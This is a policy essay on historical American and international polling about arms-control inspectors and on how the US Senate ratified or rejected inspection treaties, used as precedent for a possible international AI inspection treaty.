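Most Americans accepted the idea of international arms inspectors from the first months of the nuclear age, even if the inspectors would come to the United States. In October 1947, 79% favoured international control of atomic energy if it meant admitting United Nations inspectors to their own country as well as to all others. But only 41% would have given an international agency all the information it needed about atomic energy. These polls were about bombs, and nobody appears to have asked people whether they would accept inspectors in their own country for AI.

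### "Any property in any country"

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a non-profit polling organisation, asked Americans whether inspectors from "the world organization" should be able to search any property in any country at any time for signs of bomb-making. Each team would have a Russian, an Englishman and an American. This scheme was more intrusive than most current proposals for AI. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a review of more than 500 American surveys, reports that 75% thought there should be such inspections.

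NORC then asked those 75% whether they would let the inspectors search American property if this meant the inspectors would learn how the United States made its bombs. More people were willing than thought this was going too far, but Graham calls the willing a plurality, a word he uses only when the largest group is below 50%. Support therefore fell from three quarters of Americans to less than half once the question mentioned revealing how the bombs were made.

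That follow-up mentioned both American property and the secret of the bomb, so it doesn't show which one people objected to. A later NORC question helps separate the two. NORC asked people whether they would favour international control of atomic energy if it meant accepting each of five conditions.

| Condition | Feb 1947 | Oct 1947 | Oct 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors check the US and all other countries | 67% | 79% | 77% |
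| The US stops making atomic bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| An international agency controls US atomic factories | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| The US destroys the bombs it has | 39% | 40% | 57% |
| The US gives the agency all the information it needs | 40% | 41% | 45% |

Inspection was the most popular condition each time the question was asked, even though respondents were told that "we, as well as all other countries" would have to admit inspectors. The main obstacle was the release of information. In October 1947, at least 38% of respondents accepted inspectors but not the release of information.

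Gallup found the same reluctance when it asked who should control the secret of making atomic bombs. In four polls between August 1945 and October 1946, between 64% and 75% wanted the United States and Britain to keep it, and at most 25% wanted to put it under the UN Security Council. In December 1945, NORC asked whether America should tell the world organisation everything it knew if Russia would let inspectors in only on that condition. Graham finds that opposition to sharing the secret outweighed the appeal of inspection in that poll too.

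Some of this opposition came from confusion. Eberhart (1947) summarises a survey from the summer of 1946, which she and Leonard Cottrell later published in full as *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age*. A third of Americans could not say what the UN was for. Most of the others opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of these opponents thought "control" meant giving the secret to foreign countries. Many had just told the interviewer that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. They did not connect the two answers, so arguing that the secret would not last might not have changed their minds.

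The Baruch Plan, which the American government proposed in June 1946, would have given an international authority power to license and inspect nuclear projects around the world, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In July, only 29% of Americans had heard of the plan, but 77% thought an international organisation should be able to punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons, which is a larger concession of sovereignty than allowing inspections. People were evidently answering on general principle, without a particular plan or campaign in mind.

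### Did distrust of Moscow reduce support?

Polls about China and AI have left open whether suspicion of a rival makes people want inspectors or give up on agreements, but the late 1940s offer some evidence. The share of Americans who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States fell from an average of 37% between October 1945 and December 1946 to an average of 22% between February 1947 and the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Yet support for inspection rose by 12 points between February and October 1947, twice as much as support for any other condition on NORC's list.

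This favours the view that distrust increases demand for inspectors, at least up to a point. It does not prove it, because nobody checked whether the people who had lost faith in Moscow were the same people who came to support inspection. In November 1946, 73% of Americans wanted the United States to reduce its army and navy if other countries did the same, but only 22% thought that all countries would agree to cut their forces and admit inspectors.

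Reciprocity probably helped as well. Support for destroying America's bombs rose from 40% in 1947 to 57% in 1949, when NORC added to the question that all other countries would have to disarm too. The Soviet Union had just tested its own bomb, so the new wording may account for only part of the rise.

By April 1954, most Americans would support an atomic agreement with Russia only if it included strict inspection. Gallup told respondents that the two governments could not agree on how to inspect each other's atomic material, and asked what the United States should do. In response, 69% chose to keep negotiating but reject any plan without strict inspection, 13% wanted to give up, and about 10% would have relaxed American demands. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of inspecting Russia, although the question said "each other".

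Pollsters asked more specific questions after President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their military bases from the air. NORC asked Americans whether they approved of letting Russian planes photograph bases in the United States if American planes could do the same in Russia. In October it also asked about letting international inspectors visit American bases "if Russia and other countries let them visit theirs too". Both questions included the respondent's own country, the rival and the exchange on offer, and would need few changes to fit data centres. In January 1958 Gallup asked about aerial and ground inspection within 500 miles of the Iron Curtain, which would have required less of Americans because the area was far from the United States.

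### A poll in six countries

The most ambitious survey on inspection came from a Columbia University project on how to police disarmament. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, argued that inspectors could easily miss a hidden weapons factory, but that building hundreds of missiles would take the help of thousands of people. He proposed "inspection by the people", which would legally require citizens to report violations to the international inspectorate. Bansak (2012) explains that a single leak could be enough to expose a secret stockpile. Lewis Bohn independently had a similar idea, which caused a considerable stir among arms control specialists, according to Portnoy in *Arms Control Procedure*.

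William Evan, a sociologist on the project, wanted to know whether the public would go along with it. In March 1958 Gallup's American institute and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper Yomiuri did so in Japan. They asked three questions:

1. Would you favour or oppose a worldwide organisation that regularly inspected every country, Russia and the United States among them, to check that none was building missiles or atomic or hydrogen bombs?
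2. If it existed, would you favour or oppose "making it each person's duty to report" any secret attempt to make these weapons?
3. If you yourself knew that someone in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organisation's office there?

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
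| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |

Support for inspection was lowest, though still high at 70%, in the two countries that already had nuclear weapons and would have had to stop making them. Melman concluded that a majority in every country was ready to cooperate with inspection by the people. This slightly overstates British willingness, since half of British respondents said they would report a violation and fewer than half said yes to every question.

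Evan had expected agreement to fall from the first question to the third, because each required more of the respondent. Agreement did fall in Europe and India, but it rose in the United States. Americans who opposed the organisation often told interviewers that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report a violation talked about obeying the law. At least 10% of Americans must have been willing to report their neighbours to an inspectorate they had not wanted. If that is typical, some opponents of an AI treaty would cooperate with it once it was law, though it is easier to tell a pollster that one would report a violation than to report one.

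To find out what the questions were measuring, Evan put them to two groups in New York with well-known views. Inspection was favoured by 97% of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and by 53% of 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stressed patriotism and military strength. The groups were hand-picked, but the narrow majority for world inspection among Legionnaires suggests that the sovereignty objection was weaker than one might expect, or that the question did little to bring it to mind. In the national sample, 59% of both Republicans and Democrats said yes to all three questions.

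In the six national samples, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing to report violations, compared with 69% of everyone else. There were only 51 scientists and engineers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The result is still encouraging for AI agreements that rely on whistleblowers, since engineers are the people most likely to recognise a forbidden training run.

Fear of war also mattered. In every country, people who were more worried about a nuclear world war were more likely to support inspection and to say they would report violations. The countries themselves followed a similar order. Japan came first both in worry and in the share saying yes to all three questions, while Britain and the United States came last in both. If d is the difference between a country's two rankings, the rank correlation across the six is

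1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77

where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Six countries ranked at random would match at least this well about one time in 20, so the pattern within each country is the stronger evidence.

The samples outside Britain and the United States were small and uneven. The Indian sample covered areas with about a quarter of the country's population and included few women, and 43% of the Japanese respondents were college graduates. Evan could not poll in the Soviet Union, and Melman doubted that a poll would mean much where people could not safely criticise the government. The same problem now affects surveys in China.

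The first question also combined inspection with a ban on the world's most feared weapons, and it did not describe what inspectors would do. Melman's book called for unrestricted access to places and people, and estimated that just inspecting the 225 American plants that made radio and radar equipment would take 2,250 to 4,500 staff. Some of the 70% would surely have hesitated if the question had included these details.

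### Expecting the Soviets to cheat

Later pollsters asked less about inspectors and more about whether the Soviet Union would keep its agreements, and most Americans doubted that it would. In seven polls between 1978 and 1985, NBC News and its partners asked whether Americans could trust the Russians to live up to agreements meant to relax tensions. Between 59% and 74% said no, and at most 32% said yes. In each of four Los Angeles Times polls from 1982 to 1985, about two thirds thought the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep its side of a nuclear weapons agreement.

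Many Americans who distrusted Moscow must still have wanted an agreement. The Los Angeles Times found in March 1982 that 66% of Americans distrusted Moscow. That May, 72% favoured a nuclear freeze, meaning a halt to new weapons on both sides, and 21% opposed it, according to figures derived from Graham's account of a CBS News and New York Times poll. If the two polls reached similar people, at least 38% must have both distrusted Moscow and favoured the freeze.

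In June 1955, a single NORC survey found that 40% of Americans wanted to sign an agreement with Russia not to use atomic weapons but doubted that Russia would keep its agreements. Asked why they would sign, some said that it would show America's desire for peace or that it was worth trying. Others said that if the Russians broke the agreement, the United States could break it too. That last reason makes sense for a promise not to use a weapon, because each side keeps its arsenal. It works less well for a limit on AI training, because a country that cheated for a year might gain a lead that its rival could not easily close.

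In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with AI agreements, about the same share as distrusted Moscow when distrust peaked in the NBC series. Distrust on that scale did not prevent broad support for nuclear agreements, and it need not prevent support for an AI agreement.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Soviet inspectors came to the United States in 1988 under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In early July, 70 of them took up positions at six sites in four western states, including a General Dynamics plant in San Diego, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Most visits were short, but the treaty allowed inspectors to stay for 13 years in Magna, Utah, a mining town of 17,000 where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for Pershing II missiles. Before they arrived, Time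 magazine found the town "unfazed."

Representatives of the governor and the city met the first 22 Soviet inspectors at Salt Lake City airport on 2 July, along with journalists and local people. Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that the inspectors' leader, Colonel Anatoly Samarin, told a Soviet newspaper that the reception was a "great ceremony". The state's public safety commissioner said that Utah was "very proud" to be part of the event, according to Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors*. The president of the parent-teacher association at a Magna primary school also welcomed them.

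Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had been more suspicious. According to Deseret News' *Work Done, Russian Inspectors to Go Home*, he predicted that the Soviets would send trained intelligence agents while the United States sent hired technicians, and he worried about the defence companies within the 31 miles that inspectors could travel. AI inspectors would face the same objection about spying, which concerned what the Soviets might learn from the plant's neighbours as much as from the plant itself.

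The work was dull. Inspectors watched the gates in 24-hour shifts, walked the two-mile fence at random times, and observed or inspected every vehicle that left. Hercules was still using the plant, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed in and out each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors lived first in a Salt Lake City apartment complex and from April 1989 in new housing in the suburb of West Jordan. The American government built the new housing, which had a swimming pool and a tennis court, for $1.6 million at Soviet expense (Federation of American Scientists).

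Other inspectors came without much warning. In November 1990 a team visited Dugway Proving Ground, also in Utah, to check that a cruise missile range was still closed. Such teams named their destination only after landing in California (Deseret News' *Soviet Team Pays Dugway a Surprise Visit*, 1990). American teams made surprise visits in the Soviet Union under the same rules. Americans also watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, which had been closed to foreigners (The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*).

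The friendly reception is good evidence that Soviet inspectors could live in an American community for years, as they did until 2001, but weaker evidence of what residents thought. Nobody appears to have polled Magna residents or the workers at Hercules, and people who resented the visitors had little reason to go to the airport. Also, Ronald Reagan, a strong anti-communist, had signed the treaty, and relations with Moscow were improving. A team of Chinese engineers inspecting AI facilities during a trade dispute might be received less warmly.

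### From missile plants to data centres

In 2024, 77% of American voters favoured an AI inspection treaty, a level of support similar to that for arms inspection in older polls. General questions about arms inspection drew support from 75% of Americans in 1946, between 67% and 79% in 1947 and 1949, and 70% in 1958. Roughly seven in ten Americans may approve of inspecting any dangerous technology when the question is general. If so, the 2024 result is weak evidence of their views on data centres in particular, and the drop below half in 1946 better indicates what could happen to support once opponents start to talk about secrets.

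Fear is harder to compare. The atomic bomb had destroyed two cities, and by the summer of 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of it. No AI disaster has given people such a clear picture of what inspectors would be preventing. But half of Americans told Eberhart's interviewers in 1946 that they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to worrying. Most of the unworried accepted that it was dangerous but left the problem to the government. Similarly, the 63% of Americans who in 2026 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity may not think about it much from day to day. The 1946 polls suggest that support for inspection can be high without widespread anxiety, and the Evan poll suggests that anxiety would raise support further.

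Commerce is a larger difference. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many early proposals for controlling nuclear energy started from the fact that it could be used for both power and weapons. AI also has civilian and military uses, but in 1946 there was no civilian nuclear industry for inspectors to disrupt, whereas AI data centres already serve paying customers. Melman thought companies worried too much about inspectors learning their secrets, because a firm's technical lead depends on its ability to keep producing new knowledge. That is partly true of AI companies, but it should not reassure them much if an inspector can copy the model itself.

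Foreign inspectors have worked at private American sites before, at Hercules and General Dynamics. But both companies were selling to the government, and Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the Soviets arrived, so the inspectors were checking that production had not resumed. At an AI company, inspectors would be checking its main business, and they would need to see more. A missile stage can leave a factory only in a large vehicle, which inspectors can stop and measure at the gate. The same method would work for counting chips, but a trained model can be sent out over a network, and inspectors at the gate cannot tell what the chips inside are computing.

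## Has public support been enough to ratify inspection treaties?

Public support has not been enough to get arms control treaties through the US Senate. In one 1999 poll, 82% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve a ban on nuclear tests, but the Senate voted it down that year. The Chemical Weapons Convention had about the same support when the Senate approved it in 1997, but it passed only after critics had won limits on what inspectors could do in the United States. Both treaties concerned weapons, so applying their lessons to AI is an inference.

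### How 34 senators can block a treaty

The US president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting consent. When all 100 vote, consent takes 67 votes, so 34 can block it. Attaching reservations and other conditions to that consent takes only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Opponents with fewer than 34 votes can therefore try to add a condition that the president or the other country would refuse. A president who dislikes the result can decline to ratify, as a lawyer explains in an interview published by the U.S. Senate.

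Every state has two senators, so the 34 could come from the 17 least populous states, which run from Wyoming (589,000 people) to Kansas (2,977,000). The Census Bureau's estimates for July 2025, in a table reproduced by AGC, a construction trade group, give those states 25.2 million people in total. The country had 341.8 million, according to U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The share is

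25.2 / 341.8 ≈ 7.4%

No real vote would divide that way, because the 17 states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho. A more plausible group is the 17 least populous states that Donald Trump carried in 2024, which have 42.5 million people, or 12% of the country. Their senators could block a treaty that most Americans wanted. Voters in those states would not necessarily oppose it, since the 2024 inspection treaty had 70% support even in the most Republican congressional districts.

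Party matters more than population in a ratification vote. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, counting two senators who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). A treaty supported by all 56 would still need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them, while one supported by all the Republicans would need 23 Democrats.

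Four contested votes since the Cold War give an idea of how hard it would be to win a quarter of the Republicans. The table applies the share of Republicans who voted yes each time to the new Senate and assumes that every Democrat votes yes.

| Treaty | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total votes in the new Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 (53%) | 23 | 79, passes |
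| New START, 2010 | 13 of 39 (33%) | 15 | 71, passes |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 8 of 46 (17%) | 8 | 64, fails |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 4 of 55 (7%) | 3 | 59, fails |

A Democratic president sought consent in all four cases. Trump is due to remain in office until January 2029, so he would sign any treaty before then, and Republicans would probably be more willing to vote for it than these figures suggest. Only four Republicans voted against the INF Treaty when Ronald Reagan sent it to the Senate. Some Democrats might be less willing to support a treaty signed by Trump. For now the count is hypothetical, because his administration rejects global governance of AI and the Senate cannot vote on a treaty that no president has signed.

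### Six treaties and the polls

The next table lists six nuclear and chemical treaties alongside polls taken around the same time. The polls come from Gallup, Roper, NBC News, CNN, and a partnership of Mellman and Wirthlin that worked for supporters of the treaties.

| Treaty | Public support | Senate vote | Inspection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 63% for, 17% against (Gallup, August 1963) | 80 to 19 | None. Each side watched for tests with its own equipment |
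| SALT II, signed 1979 | About two thirds or more for a deal to limit nuclear weapons (NBC); about 40% at most for the treaty itself (Roper, 1979) | No vote | No visits. Each side used satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Roughly three quarters (several polls, winter 1987–88) | 93 to 5 | Short-notice visits, and resident inspectors at one plant in each country |
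| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 84% for, 13% against (Mellman and Wirthlin, February 1997) | 74 to 26 | Routine visits to declared military and industrial sites, and challenge inspections elsewhere |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 82% for (Mellman and Wirthlin, June 1999) | 48 to 51 | A world network of sensors, and a visit after a suspicious event if 30 of 51 council members agree |
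| New START, 2010 | 73% for (CNN, November 2010); 51% for, 30% against (Gallup, December 2010) | 71 to 26 | Up to 18 short-notice visits a year in each country |

The treaty that failed on the Senate floor was among the most popular, so support above 80% does not guarantee ratification. New START, by contrast, passed with 51% support in one of its two polls. This table can't be used to measure the effect of public opinion, because it covers only six treaties and the poll questions differ so much.

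Public opinion may still matter. All six treaties had majority support in at least one poll, and presidents may have avoided signing agreements that would have been unpopular. In a rare exception, the Senate approved both Panama Canal treaties in 1978 even though most polls found more Americans against giving up the canal than for it. Each vote was 68 to 32, one more than needed. Reagan had campaigned against the treaties, and opponents of the chemical treaty remembered this in 1997. According to *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997), one leading opponent tried to persuade Republicans that the issue could win them the presidency, as the canal had helped Reagan win it.

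SALT II, an American–Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, shows that majority support can depend on what pollsters ask. Most people told NBC they favoured an agreement that would limit nuclear weapons. Roper found much less support when it asked whether the Senate should vote for the treaty itself and mentioned that it was controversial. A senator could have cited either result. An unrelated event decided the outcome. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put the treaty aside. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would presumably stop an AI treaty in the same way, however well it had polled.

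More intrusive inspection did not obviously reduce support for treaties in the Senate. The INF Treaty, which brought Soviet inspectors to Utah for 13 years, got the most votes of the six. Krepon and colleagues call verifiability a crucial test for the Senate, and critics of both SALT II and the test ban complained that the United States could not be sure of catching Soviet or Russian cheating. An AI treaty without inspectors would immediately face the same objection, while including inspectors would prompt the objection that they see too much. Senators raised both objections at once in 1997.

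### How the chemical weapons treaty passed

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. It applies to private industry as well as armies, so inspectors can visit commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals. That makes it the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies. It should have been easy to ratify, because the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had done most of the negotiating, Congress had ordered the destruction of America's own chemical weapons in 1985, and the chemical industry and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it.

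The convention nevertheless failed at its first attempt. The Senate had agreed to vote by mid-September 1996, but President Bill Clinton did little to win votes, and his election opponent Bob Dole wrote to senators warning them against illusory arms control. The White House withdrew the treaty to avoid losing the vote. Seven months later the Senate approved it with seven more votes than it needed.

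Public opinion can explain very little of that change, because the treaty was very popular both when it was about to fail and when it passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public strongly favors CWC* reproduces a White House working group's summary of the February 1997 poll, in which 84% supported the treaty and 13% opposed it, a margin of 71 points. According to the summary, the margin had grown by nearly 10 points since the previous May, so it must have been about 60 points then.

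The politics changed in October 1996, when Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. This meant the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. Clinton then began to campaign seriously for ratification. He raised the treaty in his State of the Union address, telephoned undecided senators, and on 4 April held a White House event with former Republican secretary of state James Baker and General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Calling for the Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Shortly before the vote, the White House still counted only eight Republicans firmly in favour, 14 fewer than he needed.

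Jesse Helms would not release the Chemical Weapons Convention from the Foreign Relations Committee, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, at first backed him. To move Helms, Clinton agreed to fold several foreign policy agencies wholly or partly into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted, and to give his committee a say in paying American debts to the UN. To win over Lott, Clinton promised in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries abused two disputed articles. Bob Dole, who had opposed the treaty, endorsed it on the first day of debate. Lott followed on the second, saying the country would be "marginally better off" with the treaty than without it.

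Krepon and colleagues doubt that Lott changed many votes, and give more credit to two Republican senators, Richard Lugar and John McCain. Lugar knew the details well and sent colleagues many letters answering objections. When Republican senators worried about the burden on business, lobbyists for the companies that would be inspected told them the companies could accept it. Chemical companies had spent years helping to design and test the inspection methods. AI companies have asked governments to develop verification, but have not yet done comparable work to prepare for visits by foreign inspectors.

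### What critics got in return

The treaty forbids members to attach reservations to its articles, so the Senate wrote 28 "conditions" instead, which it declared binding on the president (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997)). Many of them only required reports or restated American policy. Two of them limited inspectors directly:

- **Samples.** No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may leave the country for analysis.
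- **Warrants.** If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, one prompted by another member's suspicions, American officials must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Clinton certified this in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997).

The 1998 law that implemented the treaty repeated the rule on samples and let the president block challenge inspections. Supporters of the treaty thought blocking one would violate a basic premise of the convention, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reported concern that such limits undermined confidence in verification and gave other countries an excuse to copy them. Krepon and colleagues expected China, Russia and Iran to do so.

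The sample rule can decide whether an inspection proves anything, because inspectors who cannot use a laboratory abroad depend on equipment inside the country they are checking. An AI version might allow inspectors to examine a company's training records only on the company's premises, using computers the host government has approved. That would protect secrets, and most American senators would probably demand it. But it would also make it easier for a host to show inspectors false records, and senators who insisted on it would have to accept the same terms for inspections in China.

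Helms and his ally Jon Kyl wanted five more conditions, which the treaty's supporters called killers because they would have kept the United States out of the treaty or broken its terms. The Senate rejected all five. It voted 71 to 29 against making ratification wait for China, North Korea and four other countries. It voted only 56 to 44 against barring inspectors from countries believed to be spreading nuclear weapons, so seven senators could have reversed the result by switching sides. A similar condition barring Chinese inspectors would be an obvious amendment to any AI treaty, and it would need only a simple majority. China would surely respond by barring Americans, so both sides might have to rely on inspectors from third countries.

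The argument over inspections continued after ratification. In mid-May 1997 Kyl was still calling the rules for inspections on American soil a "tough, tough problem", according to the Acronym Institute. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how international inspectors soon began continuously monitoring the plants that were destroying American weapons, including one at Tooele, Utah. Inspections of American chemical businesses did not begin until 2000, because Congress took until late 1998 to pass the law and officials then had to write regulations. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so nobody has tested the president's power to block one.

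### Two polls on the same treaty

Pollsters got the 84% figure by asking whether the Senate should ratify a treaty that would "ban the production, possession, transfer, and use of poison gas worldwide". The question did not mention inspectors. The Stimson Center, which was campaigning for ratification, paid for the poll, though it hired one firm with Democratic ties and another with Republican ties.

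Opponents answered in April with a survey of 900 Americans by the Luntz Research Companies, which they presented as proof of overwhelming public opposition to a "flawed" convention. In a rebuttal archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty's supporters quoted the kind of question that produced such results. It asked whether people would support the treaty if it let "UN inspectors" go to any site in the country, potentially without search warrants and at the risk of business or military secrets. The supporters pointed out that the UN would have no role in inspections. On the eve of the vote, the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that opponents had focused the debate on the convention's flaws and that the tide seemed to have turned against approval.

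Neither poll measured what Americans thought of the treaty as written. One described only the benefit, and the other described an inspection regime worse than the real one, so senators could choose the poll they preferred. The supporters' poll also found that 75% would vote for a Senate candidate who favoured ratification and 22% for one who opposed it. If senators had believed that, hardly any would have voted no, but 26 did, including the chairmen of the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees. They had good reason to doubt that many people would choose a senator because of a chemical weapons treaty.

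### Why the test ban failed

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear explosions. Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate the following year. Helms held it in committee, as he had done with the chemical treaty, and in the summer of 1999 Democrats began to demand a vote. They apparently did not know that Kyl and another Republican, Paul Coverdell, had been quietly collecting commitments to vote no and already had more than the 34 they needed.

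At the end of September 1999, Lott offered the Democrats the vote they had wanted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, to take place within two weeks. They accepted, then realised that they would lose. Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators of both parties signed a letter supporting one, but a few conservatives insisted on going ahead. On 13 October the treaty got 48 votes, short even of a simple majority. Republicans held 55 seats, as they had in 1997, but only four voted yes, compared with 29 for the Chemical Weapons Convention that year. Lugar and McCain, who had done much for the chemical treaty, voted no.

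In 1997 Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott was open to a bargain on the Chemical Weapons Convention, because he wanted things from the White House and did not want his party to appear to favour poison gas. In 1999 he opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty from the start and controlled the Senate timetable. Clinton's impeachment trial had ended that February, leaving little goodwill between him and Lott.

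Clinton had also spent nearly three months campaigning for the chemical treaty, including 30 hours of negotiations over conditions, but had less than two weeks for the test ban. He had no deadline to use as a threat for the test ban, because it could take effect only after 44 named countries had ratified it and several had not signed.

Military support does not fully explain why the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The Joint Chiefs and several former chairmen, including Colin Powell, endorsed both treaties, while former defence secretaries, including Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld, opposed both. But the directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories told senators in 1999 that they could not be certain of keeping old warheads reliable without tests. Nobody of similar standing had argued in 1997 that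 the United States needed chemical weapons.

The most important difference between the treaties is probably that the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so the chemical weapons convention required other countries to do the same. The test ban would have made the United States permanently give up nuclear testing, a way of maintaining weapons it still relied on. A cap on training advanced AI resembles the test ban in this respect. A treaty requiring other countries to adopt safety tests already mandatory under American law would be more like the chemical weapons convention, and would probably be easier to ratify.

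Low public attention allowed the Senate to reject the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 despite majority support. The vote came less than two weeks after the agreement to hold it, so few Americans can have learned much about the treaty, and a senator who opposed it was defying a majority that was mostly not paying attention. Vice President Al Gore promised to send the treaty back to the Senate if he became president, but it played little part in the 2000 election. AI is a much more prominent subject than nuclear testing was in 1999. That could help a treaty by making it politically riskier to ignore the majority, or hurt it by giving opponents a larger audience.

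Under Senate rules, an unapproved treaty goes back to the Foreign Relations Committee and stays there from one Congress to the next, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has.

### Inspection with a national security exclusion

In March 2004, the Senate consented to wider international inspection of American nuclear sites without a recorded vote. President George W. Bush, a Republican, had asked it to approve the US version of the Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access. The United States had signed that version in 1998. Richard Lugar chaired the Foreign Relations Committee when the Senate approved it.

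The United States accepts every provision of the standard protocol except where applying it would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The US government alone decides what falls under this national security exclusion. Where it does let inspectors in, it can use "managed access", such as covering equipment or restricting the route of a visit. Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

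The partial consent to inspection that the Senate gave in 2004, in effect unanimously, may be the most realistic model for an AI treaty. Inspectors would have access to commercial data centres but not to those run by the military and intelligence services, so senators who worry about secrets could vote for it.

The exclusion would do more damage in an AI treaty than it does in the nuclear one. The United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is not looking for a secret bomb programme there. American officials accepted the protocol mainly to encourage countries without nuclear weapons to do the same, and it matters little if the agency never sees a weapons plant. A limit on AI training, however, would apply to the United States itself. If military data centres were excluded, a government could move a forbidden training run into one, and China would claim an equally broad exclusion.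 Negotiators could narrow the gap by capping the number of chips at excluded sites and letting the other side check their electricity use from outside, but the Senate might see that as an attack on the exclusion.

### Ways around the two-thirds rule

Presidents make most international agreements without seeking the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, which presidents do not submit to the Senate. Barack Obama used a political commitment, which is looser than either, for the 2015 deal that gave the IAEA unusually wide access to Iran's nuclear sites. That deal took effect even though a majority of senators opposed it.

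An agreement made by the president alone works best when the inspections happen in another country. The president cannot let foreign inspectors into an American company's data centre against its wishes without a law. Companies could consent, and a president could encourage them with government contracts, but a company that had broken the rules would have a strong reason to refuse. A 1961 law also bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way except through a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would have to determine whether a stock of AI chips counts as armaments.

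The other route is to approve the agreement through an ordinary law, passed by both houses and signed by the president. Congress did this in 1972 for SALT I's five-year freeze on missile launchers and in 1993 for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which got 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 Senate votes, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. They would also need a majority in the House of Representatives. The same law could give inspectors the right to enter sites, so an AI agreement would not have to wait for a second vote as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

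Senators guard their power over arms control, however, and some might oppose an AI agreement that bypassed the two-thirds rule even if they liked its substance. In 2002 Helms and Joe Biden jointly insisted that Bush submit a new nuclear agreement with Russia as a treaty. A later Congress could also repeal the law by the same majorities that passed it.

The usual objection to these routes is that the next president can withdraw, but presidents have also withdrawn from treaties. Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty, which 93 senators had voted for, in 2019. PolicyRisk notes that presidents have done so without involving the Senate, though the practice remains constitutionally contested. Approval by two thirds of the Senate is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, but it shows other countries that an agreement has support in both parties, which makes withdrawal less likely.

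### Ratification elsewhere

The British government can ratify most treaties without winning a vote. Under a 2010 law, it must lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can ratify if neither house objects. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, while the House of Lords can only require the government to explain why it wants to proceed. Giving inspectors the power to enter private property would also require an act of Parliament, like the one Britain passed for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996. A government with a comfortable majority should be able to ratify the treaty and pass the act.

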